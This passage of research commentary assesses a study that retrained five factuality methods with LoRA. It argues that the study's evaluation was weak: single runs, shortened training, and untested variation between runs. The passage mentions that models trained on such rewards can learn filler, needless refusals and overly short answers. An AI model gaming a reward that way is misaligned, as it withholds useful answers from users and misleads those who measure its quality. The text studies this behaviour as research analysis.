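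The study gives stronger evidence that the evaluations were weak than that the methods don't work. Each method was trained only once on the common model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Several runs were much shorter than the originals. For example, FAITH's reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of its data in the original-setting test. The significance tests account for the choice of questions, but not for how a second training run might differ. Larger models or full training could give better results.

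KLCF was not among the five, and none of them uses a trained confidence judge to score the claims in a long answer. FAITH comes closest to self-assessment, but its collapse into very short answers came from its fine-tuning data, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether the confidence estimates were useful. The study therefore doesn't show that rewards based on self-assessment fail. The problems with filler, refusals and brevity can still occur with these rewards, because they arise from how a reward combines its scores and from the answers a model learns to imitate, whether the scores come from a search engine or from the model's own knowledge.

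Li and colleagues have released KLCF's code and models, so another group could check the models' claims against web evidence, filter out irrelevant claims and count the facts lost from the base model during training. Only measuring variation between runs would require new training.
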